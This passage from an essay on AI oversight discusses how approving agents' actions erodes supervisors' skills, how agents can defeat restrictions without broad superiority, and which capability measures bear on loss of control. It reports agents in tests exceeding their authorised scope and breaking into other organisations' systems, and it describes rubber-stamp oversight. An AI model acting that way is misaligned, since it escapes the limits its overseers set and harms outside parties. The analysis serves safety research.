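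*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar process in individual workers. Regulators and companies often rely on a person to supervise the agent and approve its important actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that doing this job weakens the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, and asks for approval so often that the supervisor stops paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

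In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. She called this an irony of automation. A person who learns a job with an AI agent from the start may never know enough to check the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train models on people's feedback, so careless approval could also make later models worse.

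This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that more and more people will make their living by controlling AI, because people might do that job badly even if AI stopped improving. The size of the effect is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of older automation, research on chatbots and users' own reports, and the evidence about long-term use of agents is still preliminary. Their remedies include interfaces that make supervisors stop and think, regular staff rotation, and practice to maintain supervisors' skills. All of these take time, so a company whose competitors skip them will be tempted to skip them too.

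### Breaking limits without being ahead

A system that is still worse than people at most things can also escape human control over a particular outcome, because it only needs to be good enough to defeat the restriction in its way. Arbital puts the danger point at roughly human ability, because from then on a barrier that a capable person could get through shouldn't be relied on. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their authorised scope during tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

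These failures can happen without a deep conflict of goals, because an agent may break a rule just to finish its task. They also become more likely as an agent performs more tasks. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding its limits on each independent task, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand tasks. At that rate, a company that runs millions of tasks can expect it to happen thousands of times.

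After an agent gets past a restriction, people can often stop it and repair the damage, so a single breach is far from a general loss of control. But an average capability score gives little warning of such a breach. A developer would learn more by testing the agent against the actual restriction and recording how often it tries to get past restrictions when it has a safe, permitted alternative.

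### Matching measures to premises

A measure of capability can support one premise and have no bearing on the others.

| Measure | Premise it can inform | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contest ratings | 2, better at the deciding activities | Apply to one game and one pool of opponents |
| Universal intelligence | 2, weakly | The weights may favour environments that don't matter to people |
| Optimisation power | 2, and 3 if the baseline includes the agent's resources | Depends on what would have happened without the agent |
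| Ability scores and time horizons | 2 | Mostly cover tidy tasks with no opponent |
| Simulated and real businesses | 2, and 1 when records show deception | Instructions and weak penalties can explain misconduct |
| Runs with harmful tactics allowed and then banned | 1, conflicting goals | Show obedience only under the tested conditions |
| GDPval and the Remote Labor Index | 2, and 4 by showing which work people could hand over | Leave out long-term projects and rivals |
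| Odds games and success at each budget | 3, whether resources make up the difference | The exchange rate may not hold in other activities |
| Persuasion and forecasting against people | 2 | The result depends on which people, tools and time limits |
| Whether human advice still improves results | 4, whether people can correct the system | Good advice doesn't help if the system can ignore it |
| Oversight success across a rating gap | 4, whether people can stop it in time | Varies greatly with the setting |
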